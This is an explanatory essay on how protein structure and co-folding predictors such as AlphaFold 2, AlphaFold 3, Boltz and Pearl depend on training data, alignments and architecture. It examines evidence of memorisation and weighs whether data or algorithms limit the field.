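Training on the network's own confident predictions improved accuracy considerably. These predictions made up three quarters of the examples in the final training, and PDB structures made up the rest. The second network could learn from the first network's predictions because the first made them from full alignments, while the second had to reproduce them with less information, from thinned alignments and fragments of the chain. The architecture also reached high accuracy when trained on PDB structures alone.

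### What the model receives at the time of use

Accuracy falls substantially when an alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, but improves little beyond about 100. These counts give near-identical sequences less weight because they add little information. Jumper and colleagues suggest that the network needs the alignment to find the rough shape, but can refine that shape with little further use of the alignment. This agrees with their test of smaller databases, in which accuracy barely changed for most proteins but fell by more than 20 points for a few.

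An alignment with few relatives is misleading because many pairs of positions look correlated by chance. Suppose each position in each relative is positively or negatively charged at random. With five relatives, two unrelated positions have a 1 in 32 chance of carrying opposite charges in every relative. A chain of 300 amino acids has 44,850 pairs of positions, so about 1,400 pairs would look perfectly correlated by chance. With 30 relatives, the chance for each pair falls to about one in a billion. Real relatives share ancestors, so a predictor needs more of them than it would if they were independent.

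The threshold is not absolute, since AlphaFold 2 scored 87 on Orf8, a protein of the virus that causes Covid-19, from only a few dozen sequences. But *Boosting AlphaFold Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction through MSA Engineering* (Liu, Neupane and Cheng, 2025) reports that at the 2024 CASP, the AlphaFold models predicted most single chains accurately but still had trouble with some proteins whose alignments were shallow or noisy. The paper's own system built several alignments for each protein, generated many candidate structures and ranked them. It improved the input to existing predictors and the selection among their outputs, and it did better than a standard version of AlphaFold 3, the successor to AlphaFold 2.

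The deployment context also limited AlphaFold 2 because the model did not receive the other chains in a complex, and some proteins take their shape mainly from contact with those chains. It scored below 70 on only five of the roughly 100 targets in 2020, and three of those were parts of larger complexes. Laboratories had determined the other two structures by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), whereas most PDB structures come from crystals. The low scores on those two could be due to the model's training data or to errors in the measured structures, since NMR can be less accurate.

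### Retraining on a fraction of the archive

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 without its training code. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFold*, rebuilt the system so that anyone could train it, and matched the original's accuracy. They then kept the algorithm fixed and reduced the training data. Short runs were enough to compare datasets because the network reached about 90 per cent of its final accuracy in 3 per cent of the training time.

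In one set of experiments they chose protein chains at random. In another they removed whole kinds of structure, as classified by CATH. CATH first sorts protein domains into classes, by whether they consist mainly of helices (coils), mainly of sheets (strands lying side by side) or of both. It divides these classes into 42 architectures, which describe the overall arrangement of the helices and sheets, and then into 1,385 topologies, which also reflect how the chain connects them.

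The table shows accuracy on a common set of recently determined structures, measured by lDDT. This score compares the distances between nearby amino acids in the predicted and true structures, and a perfect score is 1. The fully trained system scores about 0.90.

| Training structures | Number of chains | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | about 132,000 | 0.83 |
| Random sample | 10,000 | 0.81 |
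| Random sample | 1,000 | 0.64 |
| A tenth of the topologies | about 6,400 | 0.68 |
| A twentieth of the topologies | about 2,000 | 0.57 |
| Mainly helices | 15,400 | 0.69 |
| Mainly sheets | 21,100 | 0.71 |

Removing more than 90 per cent of the chains at random lowered accuracy by only about 0.02. Covering many topologies mattered more than having many chains. Two thousand chains from a twentieth of the topologies gave a worse model than 1,000 chains chosen at random, and 21,100 chains consisting mainly of sheets gave a model 0.10 less accurate than 10,000 random chains did. Accuracy varied somewhat between repeated runs, but a difference of 0.10 is large for this measure. An engineer with a limited budget would therefore gain more from a new type of protein than from another relative of a familiar one.

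The common test set contains many kinds of structure that the models had trained on, so Ahdritz and colleagues also tested them on kinds left out of training. A model trained on a twentieth of the topologies scored nearly 0.6 on proteins from topologies absent from its training data. Models trained mainly on helices or mainly on sheets scored above 0.7 on domains that contain both.

Lsi1, a channel in rice that carries silicon, is almost entirely made of helices. The helix-trained model predicted it well, while the sheet-trained model misaligned the helices and inserted a sheet that does not exist. On TMED1, a human protein made largely of sheets, the sheet-trained model did well and the helix-trained model did poorly. Neither poor prediction was a complete failure. The helix-trained model often put the chain in about the right place but did not position the atoms precisely enough to form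 proper sheets. The restricted training sets still contained a few examples of the missing element, so each model had very little relevant data rather than none.

Ahdritz and colleagues infer that the network learns local patterns that recur in many proteins, rather than whole folds. The order in which it learned supports this, since early in training it scored above 50 on fragments of ten amino acids but below 10 on whole proteins. If so, a fold can be classified as new and still consist of patterns the network has learned from other proteins. Similarly, Bayesian Program Learning could recognise new characters because they consisted of familiar pen movements.

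### How much data the new design saved

The model trained on the smallest random sample scored 0.64, slightly above the first AlphaFold's median of 0.62 in 2018. Since Ahdritz and colleagues count more than 100,000 chains in the older system's training data, they conclude that AlphaFold 2's architecture is 100 times as data-efficient.

That factor is too uncertain to rely on. *Deep learning methods in protein structure prediction* puts the first AlphaFold's training set at roughly 29,000 proteins, which would reduce the factor to 29. The two scores also come from different proteins, and the older system had the harder test because CASP chooses targets that are harder than most new structures. A fair comparison would train both networks on the same chains and alignments and test them on the same proteins. The newer design would probably still have a large advantage, because 10,000 chains were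 enough for it to score 0.81.

These experiments have a more basic limit: they removed structures from the training set but left the alignments intact, so the model still had evolutionary evidence about a missing kind of protein when it had to predict one. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaFold 2 learns to predict structures from alignments, not from single sequences. They also note that earlier methods could recover some structures from coevolution without training on any experimental structures.

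The experiments therefore show that AlphaFold 2 needs surprisingly few structures, but not that it needs little data, because its design made better use of billions of sequences that biologists had collected for other purposes. For a molecule without so many known sequences, the same architecture may need many more measured examples. RNA is a possible test, since the PDB held only 1,664 RNA structures when Ahdritz and colleagues wrote, though RNA sequences do show coevolution.

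### Built-in assumptions in place of data

One explanation for AlphaFold 2's success is that its designers used the alignment and the table of pairs to supply knowledge that the model could not have learned from a dataset as small as the PDB. A common guideline for language models is to train on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight, but by one estimate AlphaFold 2 had 0.38 data points per weight.

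The comparison illustrates how scarce structures are, but it does not measure information. A token of text and a measured position in a protein are different kinds of data, and the estimate omits the alignments that accompanied every training protein.

An informal experiment from 2026 tested the same idea in a setting where data could be simulated as needed. Five small networks learned to predict how three bodies move under one another's gravity. Each had 36,000 to 39,000 weights and trained on the same 20 million simulated samples, so the algorithm varied while the data stayed fixed. Two of the networks, a multilayer perceptron and a transformer (the general architecture behind language models), had no physics built in. Two others used the system's energy. One was penalized for failing to conserve it, and the other derived the motion from it. The fifth, a graph network, calculated the effect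 of each body on each of the others.

The graph network was the most accurate. The two networks with energy built in did worse, although conservation of energy is a correct law, so a true assumption is not always the most helpful one. Representing pairs helped more here, and AlphaFold 2's pair table has a similar role.

A larger transformer partly caught up. It had a million weights, about 13 times as many as the largest graph network, and trained on three times as much data. Both networks trained on 10-second runs. In 30-second test runs, the graph network was more accurate for roughly the first 10 seconds, and the transformer was more accurate after that. The transformer's later advantage may come partly from extra input, because it received the last eight positions while the graph network received only the current one.

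Neither network had learned the law of gravity. When they started from an arrangement like the Sun, Earth and Moon, both failed within 10 seconds. The graph network sent the Earth towards the Sun. The transformer predicted the Earth's orbit more accurately but moved the Earth and Moon out of the plane in which all three bodies had started, although no force acted in that direction. The suitable inductive bias had greatly reduced the data needed for familiar kinds of motion, but neither it nor the larger training set was enough for an unfamiliar arrangement. Both networks are small, and we can't infer from this experiment how a much larger one would behave.

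### Simpler networks that learned from AlphaFold

Later protein models seem to weaken the case for specialised design. Meta's ESMFold replaces the alignment with a language model trained on protein sequences. Apple's SimpleFold is even less specialised. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* says it has a simpler architecture than AlphaFold and uses no alignments, and *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* calls it a small variation on the transformer.

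However, neither model learned from experimental structures alone. Meta added about 12 million structures predicted with AlphaFold 2 to ESMFold's training data, and Apple trained its largest SimpleFold model on around 9 million predicted structures as well as the PDB. Because both the algorithm and the data changed, the results show that a simpler network can learn much of what AlphaFold 2 does once AlphaFold 2 has produced millions of examples, but not that it could have learned this from the PDB of 2018.

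ESMFold also differs less from AlphaFold 2 than it may appear to. Ahdritz and colleagues list it among the systems that build on their reconstruction of AlphaFold 2. Its language model was trained on millions of natural sequences before any training on structures, so ESMFold gets evolutionary information from the model's weights instead of from an alignment. *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design*, a review from 2024, still recommended AlphaFold 2 and more work on the alignment for a single protein. It said language models were probably better when there is no alignment or for a very large number of predictions.

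To test whether the specialised design is still necessary, someone could train SimpleFold's architecture and AlphaFold 2's on the same experimental structures, without predicted structures and with equal access to natural sequences. If SimpleFold's simpler network matched AlphaFold 2's when trained on 10,000 chains, the argument for the specialised design would be much weaker.

### Proteins without relatives

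Designed proteins are harder to reconcile with the view that AlphaFold 2 depends on coevolution. Scientists invent their sequences, so these proteins have no evolutionary relatives. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* suggested in 2021 that the system might not work well on them. But it often predicts their structures accurately, and laboratories use it to choose which designs to make. *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* reports that the success rate of designed proteins rose about tenfold within months of this screening becoming possible.

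In the essay's explanation, prediction involves searching for possible shapes and judging which is best. For natural proteins, the alignment narrows the search. Designed proteins tend to have regular, very stable shapes, which are easy to find even without an alignment. For these, the network needs only a good way to judge candidates. This amounts to an approximate energy function, because a protein normally settles into a low-energy shape.

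James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov found evidence for such a learned energy function. They gave AlphaFold 2 candidate structures as templates, without an alignment, and its confidence scores helped distinguish accurate candidates from inaccurate ones. If this is right, the network learned something from the PDB that applies beyond evolutionary families. Learning it may also take a full training run. Ahdritz and colleagues caution that their briefly trained models had not acquired this energy function, so a model that reaches a good lDDT score after training on 10,000 chains may not judge new designs well.

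*Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* (2022) tested the successive shapes that several predictors generate against experimental evidence about how proteins fold. AlphaFold 2 matched the evidence about 61 per cent of the time. An older method, which combines coevolution with energy minimisation, did better than several of the deep learning systems. These results do not rule out a learned energy function, because a network could learn to rank finished shapes correctly without learning how proteins reach them.

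AlphaFold 2's success with designed proteins may also owe more to its training data than it first appears. Laboratories mostly make the designs that AlphaFold 2 predicts with high confidence, so designs on which it would fail are less likely to be tested. The essay adds that, in competitions to design proteins that bind a given target, similarity to structures already in the PDB seems to be the best predictor of success. A designed protein with no relatives can still be made of parts that are well represented in the PDB. A more demanding test would use stable designs whose local structure is rare in the PDB, including designs that AlphaFold 2 had predicted with low confidence.

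## Drug binding and changing shapes: where protein predictors fail and why

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape largely from evolutionary patterns in the sequences of related proteins. Drug designers also need to know how a small molecule sits in a pocket of the protein. A drug has no evolutionary relatives with sequences to align, so predicting how it binds has to be done without much of the information that made AlphaFold 2 successful.

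AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts the structure of the protein and the bound molecule together. Other groups soon built similar co-folding models, including Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1. These models start with atoms in random positions and move them into place in many small steps, a process called diffusion. The protein's sequence, its alignment and a description of the molecule guide the steps.

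In early tests on PoseBusters, a standard set of complexes, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81 per cent of the molecules within 2 ångströms of their measured positions, compared with 38 per cent for the best earlier deep-learning method (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025, *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*). But most of these complexes were not very different from those in the training data. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) found that 87 per cent of them scored above 50 out of 100 for similarity to a training complex.

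### Accuracy and similarity to the training data

Škrinjar and colleagues assembled Runs N' Poses to separate familiar cases from unfamiliar ones. The set contains 2,600 high-resolution complexes that the PDB released after 30 September 2021. The four models they tested (AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1) had trained only on earlier structures. The team counted a prediction as correct if the ligand, the bound molecule, lay within 2 ångströms of its measured position and the distances between ligand and protein were also accurate.

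A late release date does not make a complex new, because laboratories often publish many structures of one protein with slightly different ligands. One cluster in Runs N' Poses contains 171 structures of the same coronavirus enzyme. The researchers therefore compared each test complex with the training data and calculated

similarity = pocket coverage × ligand overlap.

Pocket coverage is the share of the test protein's pocket that the training complex also has. Ligand overlap measures how closely the two bound ligands match in the space they fill and in the type and location of their chemical features. Similarity is the product of the two, so a training complex with 90 per cent pocket coverage but only 50 per cent ligand overlap has a similarity of 45.

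All four models became less accurate as similarity fell. A trade article, IPT Online's *Co-Folding Models*, puts the success rate at about 20 per cent for the most unfamiliar ligand positions. That figure is rough, because few test complexes are so unfamiliar. In a version of the test that leaves out ligands common in the training data, Polaris' *Runs N' Poses* lists 76 of 2,073 complexes in the lowest similarity group. With 76 cases, a measured rate of 20 per cent would be uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way.

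The decline could mean that the models memorise, or that unfamiliar complexes are harder for any method. Škrinjar and colleagues checked this with a conventional docking program, which fits a ligand into a rigid pocket using an approximate physical score. They removed each ligand from its measured structure and had the program put it back. It did about equally well at every level of similarity, so the unfamiliar complexes are not physically unusual. However, they had given the program the protein in exactly the shape it takes with that ligand bound. When they gave it AlphaFold 3's predicted protein structure instead, its success again depended on similarity.

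Another control copied the ligand's position from the most similar training complex and adjusted it slightly. Where similarity was high, this came close to AlphaFold 3's accuracy in placing the ligand. The procedure is unusable in practice because it requires the true structure to choose which complex to copy. The result shows that copying would be enough to explain much of AlphaFold 3's success on familiar complexes, though it doesn't prove that AlphaFold 3 copies.

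The models usually found the right pocket, and at least 90 per cent of each model's predictions gave it roughly the right shape. The main difficulty was therefore predicting an unfamiliar ligand position in an otherwise familiar pocket. Small errors in the pocket may have contributed, since a slightly misplaced side chain can block a ligand.

Better selection among a model's predictions would not solve the problem. Each model made 25 predictions per complex, and even when the researchers used the true structure to pick the best one, success still fell as similarity to the training data fell. For many unfamiliar complexes, none of the 25 predictions was correct.

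*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* reports more favourable results. It tested three models on 551 complexes of one enzyme, Mac1, including ligands unlike those in the training data. Of the 489 complexes with clear enough measurements, the models put 90 to 92 per cent of the ligands in the right part of the pocket, compared with 80 per cent for docking. This standard is easier than the one in Runs N' Poses because only the ligand's centre had to be close. Because every complex involves Mac1, the results do not show how the models would do on an unfamiliar protein. According to the published reviews of the study, the models also failed to capture rare changes in the protein's shape.

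### What similarity scores miss

Earlier tests often treated a protein as new if its sequence was less than 40 per cent identical to any in the training data. But proteins below that threshold can belong to the same family and share a fold, a pocket and a way of binding. The AlphaFold 3 team also compared ligands by their "fingerprints", which record the chemical fragments in a molecule, and used a threshold of 85 per cent similarity. Škrinjar and colleagues found pairs of ligands below this threshold that bind in almost the same position in almost the same pocket.

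Their own score detects such cases, but calculating it requires the ligand's measured position. A chemist with a new candidate drug does not have that measurement, so the score can help evaluate a model afterwards but not decide whether to trust a new prediction.

Predictions can also be wrong when the complex closely resembles one in the training data. In one example, all the models gave part of a ligand the wrong handedness, although the chemical description they received specified the right one. They may have reproduced the handedness in the closest training complex. Small chemical changes can also matter a great deal in drug design. *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* describes two molecules from the development of the drug doramapimod that a similarity score would treat as near-duplicates. They differ by a single methyl group (one carbon atom with its hydrogens), yet one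 is 250 times as potent as the other.

### Changing the pocket and keeping the ligand

Masters and colleagues tested memorisation more directly by altering a protein so that its ligand should no longer fit. They used CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. Eleven of its amino acids have side chains that touch the ATP. They changed all eleven to glycine, which has almost no side chain, then to phenylalanine, which is bulky and would fill the pocket, and finally to amino acids with roughly opposite properties to the originals.

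They ran each version through AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. They also simulated the atoms' movements to estimate how often ATP would stay bound.

| Pocket | ATP bound in simulation | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 61% | All four models find the known position |
| Glycine | 42% | All four keep ATP there |
| Phenylalanine | 0% | Two keep ATP fully inside, two shift it but stay near the pocket |
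| Opposite properties | 0% | ATP stays in the original pocket |

The glycine result is the best known, but it is the weakest evidence of failure. In the simulation, ATP stayed bound 42 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent in the unaltered protein, because it could still touch the protein's backbone and nothing blocked the pocket. A prediction that keeps ATP in place is therefore not clearly wrong. The other two changes are better evidence, since ATP did not bind in the simulation and several predictions had overlapping atoms.

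The same problem appeared with MEK1, which, unlike CDK2, was not in the training data. Three of the four models kept the ligand in nearly the same position after every change, and the fourth had never placed it correctly. The researchers also altered the pockets of 285 other complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. In more than half of the cases where it had placed the ligand correctly before the change, it kept the ligand in the same position.

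The models did respond to some changes in the ligand, but not always correctly. Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which makes it bulkier and less able to form hydrogen bonds. In the simulation, the probability that it stayed bound fell from 91 per cent to 81 after one methyl group, 6 after two and 0 after three. AlphaFold 3 moved the sugar out of its pocket gradually, while Boltz-1 kept it close to the original site even after all the additions. Chai-1 moved it out after the first methyl group, when binding was still likely in the simulation.

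The learning algorithm may not be the only source of these errors. Masters and colleagues point out that a search for relatives of the altered protein probably returns the same sequences and known structures as a search for the original. Most of the model's input would still describe a protein with a working pocket. Running the altered proteins without an alignment or known structures would test this explanation. The training data may also contribute, because a laboratory can publish the structure of a complex only if the ligand bound, so the archive has few examples of a pocket that a familiar ligand does not enter.

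### Familiar families and binding strength

Drug designers need to know how strongly a ligand binds as well as its position. Some newer models also predict this strength, called affinity. *MIRAGE* (Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay, 2026), a preprint from the company DeepBio Scientific and the University of Central Florida, tested two of them, Boltz-2 and Nesso-1.

They grouped proteins into families with at least 30 per cent identical sequences and counted how many structures each family had in PDBbind, a collection of complexes with measured affinities. They then calculated the correlation r between predicted and measured affinity for each level of support. The family generalisation gap is

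r (families with at least 301 structures) − r (families with one structure).

For comparison, they trained simple methods without data from the family under test. The table shows the gap on the 2,147 complexes for which Nesso-1 made predictions.

| Method | Gap |
|---|---|
| Nesso-1 | +0.45 |
| Random forest, trained without the test family | −0.08 |
| Most similar ligands, trained without the test family | −0.04 |
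| gnina, a learned docking score | +0.07 |
| smina, a conventional docking score | +0.13 |

Nesso-1 was much more accurate on well-studied protein families than on others, but the simple methods were not. Similarity between ligands did not have the same effect, so accuracy followed how familiar the protein family was rather than how familiar the drug molecule was. Boltz-2 showed the same pattern, but it made fewer usable predictions, and one check on its accuracy gap was inconclusive.

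A model can score well by recognising a protein's family, using very little chemistry. A predictor that gives every ligand the average affinity for its protein's family reached a correlation of 0.56 under an ordinary random split, close to the co-folding model's overall 0.59. On families with five or fewer structures, the random forest scored higher than Nesso-1 (0.41 versus 0.32).

Unlike Runs N' Poses, MIRAGE measures familiarity by the number of known structures. All its complexes were public by 2019, so the models may have trained on the test structures themselves, even those from rare families. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues also acknowledge that this count is only a proxy for what a model trained on, and that rare families could be harder for other reasons.

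Their most useful experiment for attribution kept Boltz-2's weights fixed and changed only its input. Without an alignment, Boltz-2 placed 2 per cent of ligands correctly in 50 proteins from rare families and 66 per cent in 50 from common families. With an alignment, its success rose to 46 per cent on the rare families and stayed at 66 per cent on the common ones. The alignment corrected 22 of the 50 rare-family predictions and spoiled none.

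Much of this failure therefore happened because the model lacked information when it was used. Boltz-2 had learned in training to use an alignment, and on common families it could do equally well without one. Other models may depend on alignments to different degrees. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking* found that AlphaFold 3 depended heavily on them, but Chai-1 and Boltz-1 did not. It also found that ligand positions unlike those in the training data remained difficult to predict.

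### Proteins with more than one fold

Some proteins switch between two stable folds, often in response to events in the cell. A predictor that returns only one of the folds is useful for many purposes but doesn't show how such a protein works. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* uses the term "dominant" for the fold that models tend to return.

In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) combined more than 280,000 predictions from several versions of AlphaFold 2 and 3. Chemistry World reports that the predictions included both known folds for 32 of the 92 fold-switching proteins that were probably in AlphaFold's training data, and for one of seven that probably were not. That last protein had a relative in the training data that also switches folds.

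The difference between 35 per cent and one in seven is not strong evidence by itself. If the true success rate were 35 per cent for both groups, there would be about a 24 per cent chance of at most one success among seven proteins. The failures on familiar proteins are more informative. AlphaFold missed the second fold of 60 proteins that it had probably trained on, so having both structures in the archive was often not enough for it to predict both.

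In *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of fold-switched conformations* (2024), Schafer and Porter tested for memorisation by using CFold, a version of the AlphaFold 2 network trained on fewer structures, to predict the second folds of eight proteins. They concluded that AlphaFold 2's success with such folds depended on its training set.

The algorithm may also contribute to these failures. The review *Fold-switching proteins* notes that models miss a protein's second fold even when the alignment clearly contains coevolution that supports it. In these cases, the input contains the required information, but the model does not use it.

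### What repeated predictions reveal

A single predicted structure shows little about what other shapes a model could produce for the same protein. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) introduces a way to explore those shapes in Boltz-2, which turns a series of random numbers into a structure. The method slightly alters some of these numbers, generates a new structure, and either moves to it or keeps the old one. Repeating this many times traces a path through the shapes the model can produce.

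Such a path could spend nearly all its time on common shapes, so the method adds a penalty V that grows for shapes it has already visited. It accepts a new structure with probability

min(1, e^(V_old − V_new)),

which favours shapes it has rarely visited. A later correction removes the effect of the penalty and estimates how often the original model would produce each shape.

For EF-Tu, a protein whose parts move relative to one another, this produced compact, half-open and open shapes. The movements resembled the differences between crystal structures, and only the half-open shape was far from the training data. Boltz-2 also too strongly favoured the shapes found in crystals. Hasyim concludes that it has learned some physics and has also memorised training data. These findings are compatible because a model can produce realistic movements while giving the wrong probabilities to the shapes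 they connect.

Users can also spot unreliable results by checking whether repeated predictions disagree. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (Broster, Popovic and colleagues, 2026) examined seven models that had each made 25 predictions per complex in Runs N' Poses. In about three quarters of cases, all 25 were right or all 25 were wrong. The predictions differed from one another by an average of 0.30 ångströms when all were right and 3.11 ångströms when all were wrong.

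The researchers turned this into a score. For each of the 25 predictions, they measured the distances to its three closest neighbours among the other 24, capped each distance at 2 ångströms and divided it by 2 to get a penalty. The score is 1 minus the average penalty across all 25 predictions. For example, a prediction whose neighbours are 0.4, 0.6 and 5 ångströms away has penalties of 0.2, 0.3 and 1, which average 0.5, so its own score is 0.5.

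In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect top prediction, the correct one has the higher agreement score about 87 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for a standard confidence score that the models calculate themselves. Agreement also did better than the Runs N' Poses similarity measure, even though calculating agreement does not require the true position.

The score measures agreement among one model's predictions. Agreement between different models may mean less, because most learned from the same archive and share much of their design. Several models, for example, still placed ATP in altered CDK2 pockets where it could not bind. Broster and colleagues also warn that a single model can repeatedly give the same wrong answer. Their test used natural complexes, so it does not show how well the score would detect a memorised position in an altered pocket.

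### Three explanations

Wych's *AlphaFold Has a Data Problem* argues that the archive holds the wrong kind of data. About 82.5 per cent of its structures come from X-ray crystallography, usually at about −175 °C, and most describe a protein in a single fixed shape. Proteins in the body are warm and mobile. Developers often remove water molecules from the structures before training, although water affects how drugs bind. On this view, a model can become very good at predicting crystal structures without learning what determines binding at body temperature.

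One figure in Wych's essay is easy to misread. It gives the average R-factor of structures in the archive as about 25 per cent, and describes the models as "25% off". An R-factor compares the strengths of the X-ray spots that a crystallographer measured with those calculated from the proposed structure:

R = (sum of |measured − calculated|) / (sum of measured).

If three spots have measured strengths of 100, 60 and 40 and the values calculated from the structure are 80, 75 and 55, the differences add up to 50 and R is 50/200, or 25 per cent. This does not mean that the atoms are 25 per cent out of place, because every atom affects every spot, and part of the mismatch comes from water and movement that a single fixed structure describes badly. Such a structure can still place most of its atoms accurately. The figure supports Wych's point that the structures are simplified models of the measurements,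 but not the conclusion that their coordinates are too inaccurate to learn from.

Wych's explanation fits the trouble with fold switching, the bias towards crystal-like shapes that Hasyim found, and perhaps the poor affinity predictions. It does not explain the decline on Runs N' Poses, because the correct answers in that test are high-resolution structures from the same archive. A model that had fully learned to predict such structures would succeed on it.

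*Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* instead attributes these failures to dependence on coevolution. Alignments contain strong evidence about single proteins, weaker evidence about how proteins bind one another, and essentially none about where a drug sits. Co-folding models should therefore find pockets well but make more mistakes with the ligand, as Škrinjar and colleagues observed. The essay expects progress to come from physics or from data collected to fill the gaps in coevolutionary evidence.

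Some of the essay's evidence complicates its thesis. Antibodies provide little useful coevolution because each body generates their variable parts anew, yet AlphaFold 3's confidence scores help identify designs that work. The essay attributes this to the model's learned energy function, as it does for designed proteins. Fold switching is a separate problem for the thesis, because models fail to predict it even when the alignment contains the evidence.

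A third explanation is that the archive has too few examples, and that more structures of the existing kind would be enough. Škrinjar and colleagues provide some support for this, finding that the models did better on unfamiliar complexes when the training data had more than 100 close analogues of the ligand, usually in many different pockets. They regard data scarcity as one cause of memorisation but doubt that current designs would make full use of more data.

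Their comparison of Boltz-1 with Boltz-2 justifies that doubt. Boltz-2 trained on more than 25,000 additional PDB entries, but when each model was tested on complexes equally similar to its own training data, Boltz-2 was not clearly more accurate. The extra structures still helped by making more of the test complexes similar to the training data, which improves coverage but not generalisation. More structures can help with proteins and ligands close to those that laboratories already study, but they cannot cover chemistry as a whole, since there are roughly 10⁶⁰ possible drug-like molecules.

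Boltz-2 also trained on simulations and laboratory assays, so the comparison is an imperfect substitution test. Retraining an older design on the larger archive, with nothing else changed, would give a clearer answer. The three explanations predict different results for such experiments.

| Change | Wrong kind of data | Dependence on coevolution | Too few examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| More ordinary crystal structures | Little gain | Little gain, except from sets of closely related ligands | Clear gain on unfamiliar complexes |
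| Better physics, same structures | Some gain, especially for movement | Large gain | Little need for it |
| Measurements of movement at body temperature | Large gain | Gain if they reveal how binding works | No special advantage |

### New data and new models

Drug companies hold many unpublished structures, and some are pooling them to train models. Škrinjar and colleagues favour such efforts, including federated learning, in which companies train a shared model without handing over their data. Wych expects little improvement from more structures of the same kind. The coevolution essay argues that company archives could help more, because they contain series of nearly identical molecules with measured structures and affinities. A model might learn from these why a single methyl group matters. Companies also have records of molecules that failed to bind, which the PDB largely lacks.

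The pooled data could therefore help for several reasons. To tell them apart, the companies would have to train the same model design on the public data alone, then add the structures, the affinities and the failures separately. The test proteins would have to come from families absent from all these datasets. Otherwise a gain might only mean that the company data covered the same targets as the test.

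OpenBind, a project at Britain's national synchrotron, plans to publish data of this kind openly. According to the coevolution essay, the project aims to collect a couple of thousand protein–ligand structures a week at full scale, each with a measured affinity. That would be about 100,000 a year, compared with roughly 240,000 structures of all kinds now in the PDB. The number of different proteins will matter as much as the total. If most of the structures show related ligands bound to a few proteins, they will be better for learning the effects of small chemical changes than for predicting binding to new targets.

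Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues have already used OpenBind's data to test how well models rank 643 compounds by their affinity for one protein with few known relatives. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship, Nesso-1 scored 0.49 and Boltz-2 scored 0.40, while ranking the compounds by molecular weight alone scored 0.47. Neither model did much better than molecular weight on this protein, though a single protein can't show how they perform in general.

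Two newer models are said to have made substantial progress. The coevolution essay reports that one of them, IsoDDE from Isomorphic Labs, roughly doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the most unfamiliar cases. The company has disclosed little about the design beyond hints that it remains close to AlphaFold 3, and it may have used proprietary data. If the reported gain is real, it is evidence against a fixed limit on models of this type, but outsiders cannot tell whether it came from the algorithm, the data or both.

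More is known about Pearl, which is described in Genesis Molecular AI's technical report *Pearl* (Dobles, Jovic and colleagues, 2025). On complexes from Runs N' Poses released after June 2023, it placed 85.2 per cent of ligands accurately and without physical errors, compared with 74.4 per cent for AlphaFold 3. These figures count the best of five predictions, chosen by comparing them with the true structure, so a user who had to choose one without knowing that structure would do worse.

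Pearl used no experimental structures released after 30 September 2021 and no proprietary ones, so newly measured structures cannot explain its lead. Its developers did add a large set of artificial complexes, made by applying physics-based methods to public structures and a wide range of virtual ligands. They also changed the network so that rotating a molecule rotates the prediction in the same way, introduced five-stage training, and allowed the model to use known structures that include ligands, which can also give it more information at the time of use.

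Any of these changes could have produced the gain, and their effects may depend on one another, so adding them in a different order could change how much each appears to contribute. Dobles and colleagues report that accuracy rises with the amount of artificial data, which suggests that the artificial complexes contribute. To compare their contribution with that of Pearl's design, the researchers would also have to train an AlphaFold 3-style network with the artificial complexes and Pearl's network without them. Even then, the artificial complexes would not be purely a data improvement, because the methods that generated them contain assumptions about physics.

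Pearl's higher average also does not show whether it can generalise. About three quarters of the ligands in the full Runs N' Poses set have a similarity above 50, so a model can raise its average considerably by doing better on familiar complexes. Pat Walters compared the published results in *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For* and concluded that all the methods, including Pearl, still struggle with complexes that differ from the training data.

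## Deciding what holds back a whole field

Pearl outperformed AlphaFold 3 without any newly measured structures. A shortage of structures may still be the reason AlphaFold 3 fails on unfamiliar drugs, because the easiest way to fix a failure doesn't always match its cause. The digit reader's training data lacks crossed sevens, but a programmer could draw bars through the existing sevens in an afternoon, whereas finding enough people who cross their sevens might take weeks. Similarly, adding a few examples is sometimes the easiest way to make up for a weak algorithm.

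### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

In many tasks the error falls roughly as a power of the amount of training data. Suppose, in an invented example, that an archive's text recogniser has the error

error = k × D^(−0.3),

where D is the number of transcribed lines it learned from and k is a constant. Halving the error takes 2^(1/0.3) times as many lines, which is about 10 times. Halving it again takes another tenfold increase. An algorithm 10 times as sample-efficient would also halve the error, with no new lines.

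Suppose the archive has 10,000 lines, so it needs 90,000 more, and the new algorithm would cost $300,000 in engineers' time. At $1 a line, the data would cost $90,000 and be the better purchase. If each example were a laboratory measurement costing $1,000, the data would cost $90 million and the algorithm would be the better purchase. The break-even price is $3.33 a line. If each attempt at the algorithm had an even chance of success, the engineers would need two attempts on average, and the break-even price would double to $6.67.

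The bottleneck depends on how much improvement each input gives for its cost, so it need not be the scarcest input. People often call data the bottleneck when they mean that data are hard to get. In the laboratory example, that difficulty would be a reason to spend the money on the algorithm instead.

The calculation changes for a whole field because many people can reuse an algorithm. Ten archives with ten different scripts would need 900,000 new lines in total, but one sample-efficient algorithm might serve them all. That lowers the break-even price to 33 cents a line. A shared archive such as the PDB spreads the cost of data in the same way, so a field's bottleneck can differ from that of every organisation in it.

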